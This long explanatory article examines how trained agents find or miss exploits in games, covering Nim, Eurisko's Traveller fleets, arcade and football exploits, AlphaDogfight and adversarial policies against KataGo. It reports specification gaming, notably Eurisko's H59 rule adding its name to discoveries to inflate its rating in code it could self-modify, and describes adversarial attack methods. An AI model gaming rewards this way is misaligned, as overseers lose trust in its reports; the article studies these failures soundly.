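In Nim, one player always has a winning advantage, but learning to use it is not easy. Two players take turns removing one or more counters from a single heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. Mathematicians have known the winning rule since 1901. A player splits each heap into distinct powers of two and counts how often each power appears. If every count is even, the player to move loses against correct play. Otherwise, at least one move makes every count even, and that move wins.

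Heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 split into 1, 2+1, 4+1, 4+2+1 and 8+1. That gives five 1s, two 2s, two 4s and one 8. If the first player takes the whole heap of nine, this removes an 8 and a 1 and leaves every count even. Any move the second player makes then turns at least one count odd, and the first player can make them all even again. The first player can therefore always win.

In *Impartial Games*, Zhou and Riis (2022) trained an AlphaZero-style program on this board and on larger ones, adding a heap of 11 and then a heap of 13. In such a program, a neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search uses both to look ahead. The network then trains to match the moves the search ranked highest and the results of the games. The journal *Machine Learning* published the paper in 2026, and Queen Mary University of London publicized it that March in *AI's game playing still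 has flaws, research shows*.

The network gave the correct first move a probability of 97.9% with five heaps and 92.8% with six. With seven heaps, it gave all moves nearly equal probabilities and rated every position close to even. The first player has three winning moves in the seven-heap game, including taking 7 from the heap of eleven or 11 from the heap of thirteen. After more than 4 million simulated lines of play, the search had spent only about 1% of its simulations on each of those two moves.

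Even the five-heap program was unreliable in positions other than the starting one. With heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, the only winning move is to take 7 from the heap of nine. The network assigned a 97.4% probability to taking 8, which loses, and 4 million simulations did not correct this, even though the network itself evaluated the resulting position as lost.

Zhou and Riis also report that the network correctly judged whether a position was won or lost about 90% of the time with five heaps, just over 60% with six and roughly 50% with seven. They compare this with a coin toss, which is a lenient baseline. Once the other heaps are fixed, at most one size of the last heap makes every count even, so only 384 of the 3,840 five-heap positions are lost for the player to move. A program that always answered "won" would score 90% there, and even more on the larger boards if the test positions were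 a fair sample. The trained program's moves are better evidence of what it learned.

Zhou and Riis attribute this to parity, meaning whether a count is odd or even. Adding one counter to any heap can turn a lost position into a won one. Covering a small part of a Nim board can remove all information about who is winning, whereas someone who sees most of a chess position can still make a reasonable guess about who is ahead. A network that has learned most of the rule may therefore do no better than one that has learned none of it, and the discovery loop has no small improvement to reinforce.

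Self-play adds its own errors. The program labels every position by who won the game, and when both sides play badly, many of those labels are wrong. Training on them produces a poor network, which misdirects the search and leads to more badly played games.

Two further experiments support this explanation. In the first, Zhou and Riis replaced the network with lookup tables with a separate entry for every position. On five heaps, the tables chose the right move about twice as often as the network, so the self-play and search were working at that size.

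The second experiment changed the rules so that each player owned certain heaps and could take counters only from those. The best plan is then to take one counter at a time and so run out later than the opponent. On the same five-heap board, one player owned 15 counters and the other 10, so the player with 15 can always win by playing correctly. Within ten rounds of training, the network learned to take single counters. This game is just as lopsided as ordinary Nim, but every counter a player saves helps a little, whatever is happening in the other heaps.

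The result is more about this kind of learner than about Nim. Zhou and Riis say they did not set out to prove that AlphaZero-style programs can never master the game, and they tested mainly one type of network. Riis's online demonstration *NIM* shows that a network can do better when it is given the previous position as well as the current one. It can see what the opponent just changed and learn how to restore the balance without working out the whole board.

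An agent can also win without learning the rule. Zhou and Riis call a program a champion if it gets the best result from the standard start, and an expert if it finds the best move in every position that can arise. Suppose a game begins with one heap of two counters and a hundred heaps of one. Taking both counters from the heap of two leaves a hundred single counters, and neither player has a real choice after that. An agent that has memorised this one move is a champion of the game, much as the tic-tac-toe agent was against its script.

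### Which advantages get found

The two-opening formula roughly shows what makes an advantage easy to find. The table extends it to choices that the agent rarely tries at first or that come up in only some games. Each figure, divided by the learning rate, is the number of updates with exact gradients before the agent uses the better option 95% of the time.

| Gap in expected reward | How often the choice comes up | Initial use of the better option | Updates × learning rate |
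|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Every game | 50% | 124 |
| 0.02 | Every game | 50% | 621 |
| 0.10 | Every game | 1% | 665 |
| 0.10 | One game in 20 | 50% | 2,484 |
| 0.02 | One game in 20 | 1% | 66,508 |

A large advantage available from the opening move is the easiest to find, because every game gives the agent evidence about it. Examples include an overpowered unit that anyone can buy on the first turn and a script that mishandles the same attack every time. Small advantages take longer to find, especially once noise requires a lower learning rate. Advantages in rare positions late in the game are harder still, and by the time the agent reaches those positions regularly, it may have stopped trying the move that would exploit them.

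An agent can easily miss an advantage that needs several unusual moves in a row. If a plan needs three moves and the agent tries each one 10% of the time, the whole plan occurs in one game in a thousand, and the first two moves may lower the win rate on their own. The *Tom & Jerry* mice had this problem until they got rewards for the intermediate steps. Nim is hard for a different reason. Its advantage is large and present from the first move, but an agent that knows only part of the rule gains almost nothing.

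A developer who sees no exploit in a finished training run can't conclude that the game has none. Geodesic's agent used the honest method for a long time before it switched to the cheat, even though the task and rewards hadn't changed.

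## What did Eurisko do with the rules of a space-war tournament?

Douglas Lenat, then an assistant professor at Stanford University, built Eurisko to make discoveries in any field once someone had typed in the basics. Its most famous test was Trillion Credit Squadron, a tournament for the science-fiction game Traveller. Each player designed a fleet of warships in advance on a budget of one trillion credits, and the players then fought one another. Eurisko kept the designs that won, recorded rules of thumb about why they had won, and used those rules to decide what to try next.

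Designing a single ship involved some fifty factors, such as armour, fuel, engines and weapons, according to Johnson's *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (1984). With about ten values for each factor, there were about 10^50 possible ships, and a fleet could have up to a hundred ships. Lenat writes in *EURISKO*, his 1983 paper on the program, that most battles were tactically trivial because the two sides' designs decided the result.

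### How the program searched

Lenat had never played the game. He typed in its rules as 146 concepts, from general ones such as Game and Weapon to specific ones such as Meson Gun. He created the entry for the energy gun, a short-range weapon, on June 4, 1981, a month before the tournament.

Eurisko then designed fleets and simulated battles between them, each taking 2 to 30 minutes. After a battle, it compared the two fleets and proposed several design rules that would each have favoured the winner. It checked these rules against earlier battles. If more than one rule fit the earlier battles, it built new fleets that followed one rule and broke the others. When one design beat a second, the second beat a third, and the third beat the first, it kept all three at a lower rating and tried something very different.

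The ratings, called worths, ran from 0 to 1,000. The energy gun's worth started at 500 and fell to 100 because ships could carry enough armour to be immune to it. Since the gun could not hit anything at long range, Eurisko also concluded that a weapon that is useless at one range is probably not worth buying in quantity. Lenat considers this a good rule but says that range was not the gun's main problem. As in the discovery loop, Eurisko attributed some losses to a feature that had not caused them.

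Lenat supplied the first fleet, which had twenty large ships, each with one huge gun. Eurisko's early changes were random, but patterns soon appeared. Fleets did better with more ships, smaller ships or heavier armour. Each new fleet had to beat the previous one and a few random ancestors, so the method was an early relative of self-play. The first fleet also resembled what most human entrants would bring, so Eurisko began by learning to beat something close to its future opponents. Johnson puts the total at some 10,000 battles over several weeks.

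### Why 96 ships beat twenty

*HG Starships* (Munn, Clark and colleagues, 1995), a mailing-list discussion among Traveller players, records the full design. The purposes given below are partly the players' later deductions.

| Class | Number | Tons each | Apparent purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurisko | 75 | 11,100 | Armoured missile ship, the main force |
| Garter | 4 | 12,000 | Carrying other ships to the battle |
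| Cisor | 4 | 19,980 | Large meson gun, for use against heavily armoured ships |
| Queller | 3 | 19,600 | Destroying small, agile ships |
| Wasp | 7 | 1,000 | Small ship that is almost impossible to hit |
| Bee | 3 | 99 | Unclear |

The 75 main ships were hollowed-out asteroids. *Note to Self* (2025), a wargaming blog's attempt to check the story, explains that such hulls were cheap. They also came with extra armour. Most opponents had about twenty ships with light armour, fairly high agility and one enormous gun each. Lenat's approximate figures for the first match show how the two approaches compared:

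| | Eurisko's ships | Opponent's ships |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 96 | 20 |
| After one exchange of fire | 81 | 15 |
| After two | 70 | 11 |
| After four | 46 | 1 |

Eurisko's fleet lost 50 ships and destroyed 19, and a fifth exchange finished off the last enemy. It lost two or three ships for every one it sank, but it could afford to. Pete, in *Eurisko and TCS*, a forum thread about the tournament, attributes the win to Lanchester's law, a standard model of attrition. Suppose one side has E ships that each sink an average of e enemies per exchange, and the other has N ships that each sink n. The first side loses a fraction nN/E of its ships, and the second loses eE/N. The first side is winning when its fraction is the smaller one, which means that

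eE² > nN².

Because the number of ships is squared, doubling it helps as much as making every ship four times as deadly. If the 75 main ships did all the fighting, they destroyed 5 enemy ships and lost 15 in the first exchange. That gives e = 5/75 and n = 15/20, so the left side is 375 and the right side is 300. About 67 of these ships would have made it an even match.

Armour and some oddities in the damage rules kept n low. A hit on the crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so 370 people became 100. Eurisko therefore designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first such hit still left enough crew. Most of its ships also had a single laser, among fifty or so groups of weapons, to absorb damage. A player in Munn and colleagues' discussion pointed out that the rules let the defender choose which system of a given type a hit destroyed, so a useless weapon could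 take the hit in place of a useful one.

Eurisko found its strangest ships by accident, after a fleet in a simulation lost everything except a lifeboat. The lifeboat was so small and agile that the enemy missed it round after round. Eurisko made it a rule to include such a ship, then looked for something that could destroy one. It found a slow, unarmoured ship with the best available targeting computer and one enormous particle accelerator. Players usually ignored this weapon because its broad beam glanced off heavy armour, but it was very easy to aim. An ordinary warship would have quickly destroyed the ship carrying it, so that ship was worth including only in case an opponent brought lifeboats too.

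These ships mattered only in the final, against an opponent who also had heavy armour and few large guns. Lenat pointed out that if he was losing, he could leave the unhittable ship in front, withdraw the rest for repairs and restart the battle, as often as necessary. The opponent did some calculations and surrendered without fighting.

### Equal seats and shared habits

As with the archers, some options were stronger than others, but both players in a match had the same budget and rules, so neither started with an advantage. The whole win therefore counts as a gain from the opponents' errors, even if the rules made asteroids so cheap and lasers so useful as padding.

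Eurisko's human opponents could adapt between tournaments, but during a tournament weekend they were much like a fixed opponent. Players had to design their fleets beforehand, and one loss eliminated them, so nobody could use what they had learned from losing to Eurisko until the following year. Most also applied what works in real navies, according to Lenat, and even the game's designers had concluded from a computer model that about twenty giant ships was best.

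The runner-up's fleet was similar to Eurisko's but less extreme, so at least one other entrant had found the same weakness in the rules. *Note to Self* argues that this fleet would also have beaten all the conventional ones. If so, anyone willing to give up big guns could have gained much of the advantage, and Eurisko's more distinctive contribution may have been the lifeboat and its counter. The final ended without a shot, so nobody knows which of the two armoured fleets would have won a battle.

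Eurisko's fleet was probably not a dominant strategy in the strict sense. Players on a later page of *Eurisko and TCS* call it strong against big-gun fleets but not invincible. One favours fighters and frigates against it. Another doubts that fighters could hit anything agile and expects large guns, used carefully, to decide the outcome.

The fleet also depended on playing a single match. None of its ships could make an interstellar jump without external fuel tanks, so an enemy could have shot the tanks off, withdrawn and waited for the fleet to run out of fuel. This would have been a disaster in a longer campaign, but it didn't matter in the tournament because the fleet only had to arrive. Players still disagree about whether using the tanks was fair. One in Pete's thread says they violated the principle of the contest, and another quotes the rulebook to show that they were legal.

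### The rules change and Eurisko wins again

For 1982 the organisers banned repairs to damaged ships, which made the unhittable ship almost worthless. Lenat told Johnson that the organisers announced the final rules only about a week before the event. In the first year, that would have been too little time to evolve a fleet.

This time Eurisko already had general rules about the game. One was that the right choice was nearly always close to an extreme, but not quite at it. The 1981 fleet had followed this rule: it had 96 of a possible 100 ships, and most had agility just above the minimum. In 1982 the rule quickly led to a ship with practically no defence. Most of the new fleet was fast and completely unarmoured. It still had no large guns, even though the new tournament rules had made them much cheaper. Experienced players jeered at it, as they had the year before, and the last opponent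 again resigned without firing a shot.

The organisers had patched the exploit they had seen. But every new rule also changes which combinations of the other rules work well together, and Lenat says the 1982 rules created different combinations for Eurisko to find. Patching a known exploit doesn't involve looking for the next one, which more systematic ways of balancing a game try to do.

Some of the changes may have had nothing to do with Eurisko. In *Eurisko & Trillion Credit Squadron Tournaments*, a player replying to doomhunk recalls that the organisers announced the contest's settings several years in advance. The permitted technology level also seems to have risen by one each year. The ban on repairs is more clearly a response to Eurisko, because Lenat cites it as a change meant to remove what Eurisko had found.

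After the second win, the organisers asked Lenat not to come back. By his own account to Johnson, they threatened to discontinue the tournaments if he entered and won in 1983, and he did not want that to happen. In his own paper, first submitted in August 1982, he was still looking forward to the 1983 contest and a ban on the external fuel tanks, so the request probably came later. Some players remember that he was banned, others that he was persuaded to stay away. One player thought the request was reasonable and compared Eurisko's entry to finding the New York Yankees in an office softball league.

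### How good is the record?

Lenat wrote that Eurisko's first win made it the top-ranked player in the United States. But *Note to Self* found that there were three separate tournaments in 1981, in California, New Jersey and Wisconsin, each with a different winner, and no play-off. Eurisko won the one in California.

Descriptions of the fleets also conflict. One person in Munn and colleagues' discussion remembered reading that all the ships were identical. A player in doomhunk's thread reversed the two years, putting agile ships in 1981 and armoured ones in 1982. The listing is better evidence for 1981, since its numbers match another player's summary of the fleet published in a Traveller magazine that year. It matches Lenat's paper on the 96 ships and the 75 of the main type, but it has seven small, agile ships where he mentions one. It also gives the main ships a crew of 131 instead of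 101. The listed prices total about 1.23 trillion credits, over the budget, perhaps because ships built in series came at a discount.

No such check exists for the 1982 fleet. *Note to Self* and Pete both looked for its design and did not find it, so most of what is known about the fleet comes from Lenat's few sentences.

Every morning Lenat read the results of Eurisko's overnight run, deleted rules he thought were wrong and rewarded those he liked. He gave himself 60% of the credit for the win and Eurisko 40%, and said that neither could have won alone. By his account, the program produced all the innovative designs and flagged most of them as important, while he spotted the importance of the rest and removed errors that would have wasted enormous amounts of time. The 60/40 split is his estimate, and he did not report a run without his help.

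Eurisko could create new rules of thumb and rate them, and one of the first, H59, soon had a worth of 999 out of 1,000. Lenat could not see why until he found that whenever Eurisko made a highly rated discovery, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers, which raised its rating. H59 did nothing else. This was a clear case of specification gaming, since the ratings were supposed to reward useful rules. It was difficult to prevent because Eurisko's rules could change the program's own code, including any safeguard Lenat might add. He finally put a small part of the code where the rest of the program could not change it.

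For decades, outsiders could not examine Eurisko because Lenat kept the source code to himself and later said he had no copy. Some players doubted the program had done much. One player quoted in *Eurisko and TCS* pointed out that a battle simulator is easy to write and that running fleets against each other soon shows a person what to change. Another thought Lenat was more likely to have had help from an enthusiastic gaming club than to have built a real AI.

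Eurisko's source code turned up after Lenat's death in 2023. In *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, White_Flame describes how a search for filenames from Lenat's doctoral thesis led to an archive of old Stanford files. The archive, which had kept Lenat's files password-protected during his lifetime, contained Eurisko, its predecessor AM and files related to Traveller. Another enthusiast soon had Eurisko running, almost unchanged, in a modern version of its original programming environment.

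That settles whether the program existed and could run, but not how much credit Lenat and the program each deserve, because the code can't show what the search would have found if Lenat had left it alone each morning. A better test would rerun the fleet design from the same twenty ships, without anyone deleting or rewarding rules. Comparing the result with a plain random search on the same simulator would then show how much the rules of thumb had helped.

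## What do trained agents do to scripted opponents and lopsided simulators?

Lenat corrected Eurisko's rules every morning, so it is hard to say how much of its success came from the program itself. The agents in later cases trained without such daily editing, which makes their exploits easier to credit to the learning process. However, some of these cases have less detailed records than Eurisko's.

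### A fighter that paces until time runs out

*DIAMBRA Arena* (Palmas, 2022) presents a software package for training agents on old arcade fighting games. The reward at each step is the health the opponent has just lost minus the health the agent has just lost. In single-player mode, the agent fights the game's own scripted characters.

DIAMBRA_AIArena, the project's Reddit account, described an agent that had learned a sequence of moves that got the scripted opponent to let time run out. Another user asked whether the agent needed to pace back and forth or could just stand still. DIAMBRA_AIArena replied that the opponent chases and kills a character that does nothing, so the movement mattered. Perhaps the pacing kept the agent out of the situations that trigger the script's attacks, but DIAMBRA_AIArena did not identify the cause.

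The agent gets no direct reward for using up time, but according to DIAMBRA_AIArena, the algorithm found that doing so led to a higher total reward in the long run. That could be true, because fighting games usually award a timed-out round to whoever has more health. An agent that is ahead can then win without risking further damage and go on to the next round.

Palmas's settings suggest a simpler explanation. His agent for the game *Dead or Alive++* chose ten actions a second and had a discount factor of 0.94, so a reward counted 6% less for each step of delay. A reward ten seconds away counted for 0.94^100, or about 0.2% of its full value. An agent with these settings could hardly learn to wait for the end of a round, but it could learn that it loses health over the next second or two if it approaches the opponent and not if it paces. The clock would then run out as a side effect. Palmas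 trained agents for other games in the same way, but he does not mention the pacing, and the agent that paced may have had different settings.

The time limit applies to both fighters, and the scripted opponent could have walked up and attacked. Pacing therefore helps the agent because the opponent makes mistakes, and it would probably stop helping against a person, who would soon notice that the agent was only walking back and forth.

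### A goalkeeper lured out of goal

*Google Research Football* (Kurach, Raichuk and colleagues, 2019) introduced a football simulator with a scripted opposing team. Its simplest reward is 1 for scoring a goal and −1 for conceding one. The simulator also includes short drills, such as scoring against a lone goalkeeper.

*Specification Gaming Examples*, a copy of a widely used list, describes a player that learned, in a one-on-one drill, to kick the ball out of play instead of shooting. The goalkeeper was the only player on the other team, so it had to leave the goal to throw the ball in. This gave the attacker a clear shot.

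Throw-ins are an ordinary rule of football, and in a full match another player would take them. In the drill, even a perfect goalkeeper would have to leave the goal to take one, so much of the attacker's benefit comes from the rules. A clever goalkeeper might throw the ball far from the attacker and run back. The scripted goalkeeper fails to do this, and whatever the attacker gains as a result comes from the opponent's errors.

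The list credits the example to a conference presentation by Kurach and colleagues. Their paper does not describe it, and the trick would fail in the paper's default drills, which end as soon as the ball leaves the pitch. The player may have trained on another version of the drill. The simulator has a setting that lets play continue after the ball goes out, and *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity* (2024) used that setting in its experiments.

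Kurach and colleagues report a different exploit, in which the agent took advantage of a competent script on its own side. They had tried giving the agent an action that switched its control from one defender to another. Trained policies tended to use it to hand the defending back to the built-in program that runs the agent's teammates, so the researchers removed the action.

More recent work has tried to replace such scripts with trained players. *Human-Like Goalkeeping in a Realistic Football Simulation* (2025) tested a trained goalkeeper against the built-in one. In 400 short games, an experienced player faced one of the two at random, without being told which, and the trained goalkeeper did better. One tester liked that one-on-one chances were "no longer guaranteed goals", which suggests that people had been exploiting the script too.

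Trained agents can have weaknesses too. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) searched for situations that TiZero, an agent trained on Google Research Football, handles badly. TiZero mostly blocked opponents instead of tackling them, which left it weak against players who moved slowly with the ball. It also shot from narrow angles and sometimes sprinted back and forth for no apparent reason.

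### Dying for extra lives in Q*bert

In the arcade game Q*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of cubes while being chased by enemies. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) used a simple evolutionary method to train agents to play Q*bert and seven other Atari games. At each iteration, the method made 798 randomly altered copies of a neural network, played a game with each, and combined the changes from the best 50 into the next network.

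The reward was the raw score for a whole game. Many researchers end each training episode when the agent loses its first life, but Chrabaszcz and colleagues let the episode continue so that the agent could learn strategies that span several lives.

One agent learned to sacrifice a life to earn another. It collected some points at the start, then stopped trying to complete the level. It waited until an enemy was right next to it and jumped off the edge. The enemy followed and died, which earned the agent enough points for an extra life. The agent repeated this and could continue until the episode reached its limit of 25,000 steps.

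Q*bert has no opposing player with a score, so the split based on game value does not apply. The trick needs both a rule that turns points into lives and an enemy that follows the agent over the edge. Without the rule, the agent would soon run out of lives, and if the enemy stayed on the pyramid, the agent would lose a life and gain nothing. Removing either one ends the cycle, so it makes little sense to credit each with half the advantage.

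A second Q*bert agent exploited a bug. After finishing the first level, it jumped between platforms, seemingly at random. The game did not advance to the next level. Instead, the platforms started to blink and the score rose to nearly a million. Chrabaszcz and colleagues did not know why the game behaved this way.

The final network scored poorly in 22 of 30 runs from slightly different starts. The three training runs with the main settings also ended very differently, with average scores of 263,242, 16,673 and 5,137. Only the first average is high enough to include million-point games, and eight such games in 30 would produce about that average. So even with the same method, game and settings, only one of the three training runs seems to have found the bug, and the resulting agent could use it only about a quarter of the time.

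### Head-on attacks in the AlphaDogfight Trials

In August 2020, the US defence research agency DARPA held the final of a contest in which programs from eight teams flew simulated F-16 fighter jets. The winning program, from the company Heron Systems, then beat a human F-16 pilot, call sign Banger, in all five of their fights. The organisers' account, *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022), attributes the result to very accurate gun attacks as the two aircraft approached each other.

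Fighter pilots usually try to get behind an opponent. Heron's agent flew straight at it while firing, then veered away at the last moment, sometimes within 100 feet of a collision. The Center for Public Integrity's *Machine beats man in air combat simulations* notes that in training contests, human pilots are not normally allowed to come within 500 feet of each other or face each other directly. The distance limit prevents accidents, but it is also useful in real combat, where a pilot who destroys an aircraft at very close range may fly into the debris.

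The simulator left out that danger. Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, describe its rules and the program that came second, built by Lockheed Martin. An aircraft did damage whenever its opponent was within a narrow cone in front of its nose and between 500 and 3,000 feet away. At a distance of *d* feet, the damage per second was

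D = (3000 − d)/2500.

The formula does not account for debris or for which way the target is facing, so a shot from the front counts as much as one from behind. Pope and colleagues also do not list collisions among the events that end a fight.

Lockheed's program shows how the reward can lead to head-on attacks. The program switched between three separately trained policies. Pope and colleagues rewarded one for getting behind the opponent and pointing at it. They rewarded the other two for pointing at the opponent from any direction, and these learned to attack from all sides, including head on. Less is public about Heron's reward, which the company's vice president described as relatively simple in Overt Defense's *Exclusive Interview* (2020).

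Head-on attacks also require precision. The cone was 2° wide, so the nose had to point within 1° of the target. That allows an error of about 52 feet at the far end of the zone and 9 feet at the near end. If the two aircraft approach at a combined 1,500 feet per second, they cross the zone in 1.7 seconds. The simulator accepted 50 commands a second, enough for about 83 corrections in that time. It also gave the programs the opponent's exact position, speed and orientation, without the noise of a real sensor. Heron's lead machine learning engineer said in a question-and-answer session after the dogfight, reported by Tech Monitor, that its network could adjust the controls smoothly and often enough to make such shots.

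The organisers tried to give the pilot the same information. According to DeMay and colleagues, his virtual-reality headset showed details such as the opponent's distance, relative height and closing speed. But he had to read these from a display and respond with a joystick. GTRI, a research institute that entered its own program, adds that fighter pilots do not usually train in virtual reality.

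Both sides flew the same aircraft from neutral starting positions, so the written rules favoured neither. Banger probably lost partly through error, because he used tactics close to those for real F-16s in a game that rewarded different ones. But a pilot who copied Heron's tactics might have been unable to aim accurately enough. If the interface prevents a person from making a winning move, part of the loss is due to the rules of the simulation. The trials did not separate the pilot's error from the effect of the rules. A rematch in which the program had to cope with noisy data and a human reaction time would have helped to separate them.

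Unlike the pacing fighter, Heron's agent probably did not depend on the habits of one opponent. Tech Monitor reports that it trained against 102 other agents, and the Center for Public Integrity counts 213 kills and 16 deaths in its fights against other programs. Lockheed's program, which Heron's beat in the final, also defeated a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 weapons instructor course, five fights to none. This suggests that the advantage over human pilots was not unique to Heron's training method.

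In the match itself, Heron's agent was the fixed opponent. DIGIT reports that it could not learn during the match, while Banger, the human, changed his tactics and survived longer. In the last fight he got through the first passes by manoeuvring sharply but still lost. Five fights were too few for him to find a winning response.

The Next Web's *An AI just embarrassed the US Air Force in a virtual dogfight* (2020) quotes DARPA's programme manager as saying that, in the simulation, the agent might have been "latching onto some weird digital artifact" that nobody had considered.

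Since then, the work has moved to real aircraft. DARPA reports that AI algorithms flew a modified F-16 against one with a human pilot in 2023, and that the demonstrations continued in 2024. In April 2026, test flights also began to address the problem of perfect information. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) describes eight flights in which an AI agent used data from an operational sensor to intercept a live target 27 times. DefenseScoop's *Air Force expands autonomous flight tests with live, AI-enabled intercepts* (2026) identifies the sensor as an infrared pod. An intercept is simpler than a dogfight, so these flights do not show whether Heron's style of attack would work with a real sensor. In a July announcement (DARPA, 2026), the manager of a successor programme said that "many hard questions remain" about how well combat AI would perform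 in war and how far people could trust it.

### AlphaStar's camera and its speed

DeepMind's AlphaStar raised similar questions in StarCraft II, a game in which players command armies in real time. In matches DeepMind made public in January 2019, AlphaStar beat two professional players 5–0 each. Those versions could see all visible parts of the map at once, whereas a person has to move a camera around. They gave fewer commands per minute than the professionals on average, but could act very quickly and precisely in battle. A version that had to use a camera then lost a live game to one of the two players. That was one game by a newly trained agent, so it is weak evidence of how much the camera mattered.

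DeepMind later tightened the limits. In *Grandmaster Level in StarCraft II Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019), AlphaStar had a camera view and could take at most 22 actions in any five seconds. After training in a league of varied opponents, it still ranked above 99.8% of active players on the game's official server. This is better evidence of strategic skill than the early matches, but the limit still allows short bursts of commands and does not make them less precise.

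Reaction speed still makes it hard to compare agents fairly with people. Nguyen, Driessens and Soemers (2026) note in *For How Long Should We Be Punching?* that fighting-game agents that act on every frame have unrealistically fast reflexes. They instead let the agent learn how long to hold each action.

### How far can such examples be trusted?

Lists of examples favour the striking ones. *Specification gaming examples in AI*, the post that introduced the list with the football case, asks readers for "interesting examples" and specifies behaviours that are clearly hacks, not just poor solutions. These criteria suit a collection meant to show what can go wrong, but they exclude most of what agents do. In most of Chrabaszcz and colleagues' runs on the Atari game Seaquest, the submarine dived to the bottom and fired left and right until it ran out of oxygen. Nobody would submit that result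 to the list, though it was more typical than the million-point bug.

Details can also get lost. The list's entry on the Q*bert bug quotes the score of nearly a million but leaves out the 22 poor runs that the original account reports next. Its entry on Eurisko describes a fleet of "stationary and defenseless ships", which fits neither the armoured fleet of 1981 nor the fast one of 1982. The list's entries are therefore worth checking against the original sources, which in the football case seems to be a talk.

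The cases differ in how well people documented them and in whether anyone counted how often the behaviour occurred:

| Case | Main source for the behaviour | Reported frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Pacing fighter | Developers' forum comments | None |
| Football kick-out | List entry crediting a talk | None |
| Q*bert baiting | Paper and video | None |
| Q*bert bug | Paper and video | About 8 of 30 runs of one trained network |
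| Heron against the pilot | Organisers' paper and public broadcast | Won 5 of 5 fights |

Even the last two figures describe agents that had already learned the behaviour, not the chance that a new training run would produce it. A list of 70 striking exploits could come from 70,000 runs if one run in a thousand led to one, or from 700 runs if one in ten did. The length of the list is therefore almost no help in estimating the risk in any particular project.

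A single well-documented case is enough to show that a behaviour is possible, and a simple test can make the case much more informative. DIAMBRA's comparison with a character that stands still, for example, rules out the possibility that the script would have left any passive opponent alone. To estimate how common such exploits are, researchers would also have to report how many agents they trained and how many found no exploit.

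## Can a frozen opponent of superhuman strength be exploited too?

The pacing fighter and the football player that kicked the ball out of play both faced simple scripts. A neural network that has practised for hundreds of millions of steps is a much better player, but it too becomes a fixed opponent once its developers stop training it. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) points out that developers of safety-critical systems usually test a model and then freeze it, so that further training cannot introduce new faults.

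Any imperfect network can be exploited in principle, but it was not known how much training it would take to find a good response or how badly the network would lose to it.

### Winning without standing up

Gleave and colleagues attacked simulated robots that had learned to take and save penalties, to wrestle, and to play a game in which a runner tries to reach a line and a blocker wins if the runner fails. The robots under attack, called victims, had trained for between 680 million and 1.36 billion time steps against randomly chosen older versions of their opponents. Each robot received the positions of its opponent's joints as well as its own.

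For each victim, Gleave and colleagues trained an adversary for 20 million steps, less than 3% of the victim's training. The adversary had no access to the victim's network and received a reward only at the end of each game. Each adversary took about eight hours to train on four processor cores.

In the running game, the adversary dropped to the ground in a contorted position and never stood up, and the runner fell over without being touched. The adversary won 86% of games, while a normally trained blocker won 47%. A limp robot that did nothing won less than 1%, so the particular position mattered.

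To find out why this worked, Gleave and colleagues replaced the part of the runner's input that showed the blocker with a fixed, typical starting position, so the runner could no longer see what the blocker was doing.

| Opponent | Wins against the normal runner | Wins against the blinded runner |
|---|---|---|
| Normal blocker | 47% | 78% |
| Adversary | 86% | 1% |

When the runner could not see its opponent, it did worse against the normal blocker but almost always beat the adversary. The sight of the adversary must therefore have disrupted the runner's movements, because an adversary that was simply in the way would have stopped the blinded runner too.

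Sumo was harder to exploit because a wrestler who falls loses. The adversary knelt in the centre of the ring instead. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it, but the adversary won only 62% and 45% of games against two other victims, less than ordinary opponents did. Gleave and colleagues also counted a fall before any contact as a loss, whereas the original game treated it as a draw, so some of the adversary's wins may depend on that change.

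The attack did much worse when the wrestlers had four legs. Gleave and colleagues suggest that a simpler body gives the adversary fewer joint positions it can use to confuse its victim. Four-legged robots may also be harder to topple.

Further training helped the runner only against the adversary it trained against. That adversary's win rate fell from 87% to about 10%, but the runner lost its skill against the normal blocker. A runner trained against both opponents lost less of that skill. Gleave and colleagues then trained a new adversary against each of the two retrained runners, and both won at least as often as the first adversary had. The new adversaries lay where the runner would trip over them, which is closer to real blocking.

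These robots were still clumsier than people, so their weaknesses might have disappeared with better play.

### Victim-play against KataGo

A test in Go used a much stronger victim. Two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid. Touching stones of the same colour form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player captures a group by filling its last liberty. A group that encloses two separate empty points, called eyes, is safe because the opponent cannot fill both at once. Players may pass, and two passes in a row end the game. Black moves first, and in these experiments White received 6.5 points to compensate.

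In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo combines a neural network with a search, which is measured in visits, roughly the positions it examines before each move. The version they attacked had trained for more than 15,000 GPU days. Its network alone played about as well as a top-100 European player, and with 4,096 visits it was much stronger than any human.

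Wang and colleagues trained their adversaries with victim-play, an adaptation of the AlphaZero method. The adversary plays against a frozen copy of KataGo instead of a copy of itself, and it learns only from the positions where it had to move. If it also learned from KataGo's moves, it would learn to imitate KataGo.

The adversary's search also has to predict KataGo's replies. On its own turns, the adversary explores the move *c* with the highest value of

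V(c) + α · π(c) · √(S − 1) / (1 + S(c)).

V(c) is the average estimated result of the positions examined after move *c*, and π(c) is the probability the adversary's network gives that move. S is the number of positions examined so far from the current position, and S(c) is the number examined from *c*. The second term, weighted by α, favours moves that the network gives a high probability but the search has rarely tried.

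An ordinary search chooses the opponent's moves the same way it chooses its own, with the signs reversed, so it models an opponent that looks for the best reply. The adversary's search instead draws each reply from KataGo's network. Suppose a trap wins if KataGo misses the correct reply, which happens nine times in ten, and loses otherwise. An ordinary search eventually finds the correct reply and values the trap at close to zero, but the adversary's search values it at 0.9.

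Simulating KataGo's replies without search models KataGo exactly when it plays without search, but underestimates it when it searches. Wang and colleagues also tried running KataGo's full search for every simulated reply, but this quickly required too much computation.

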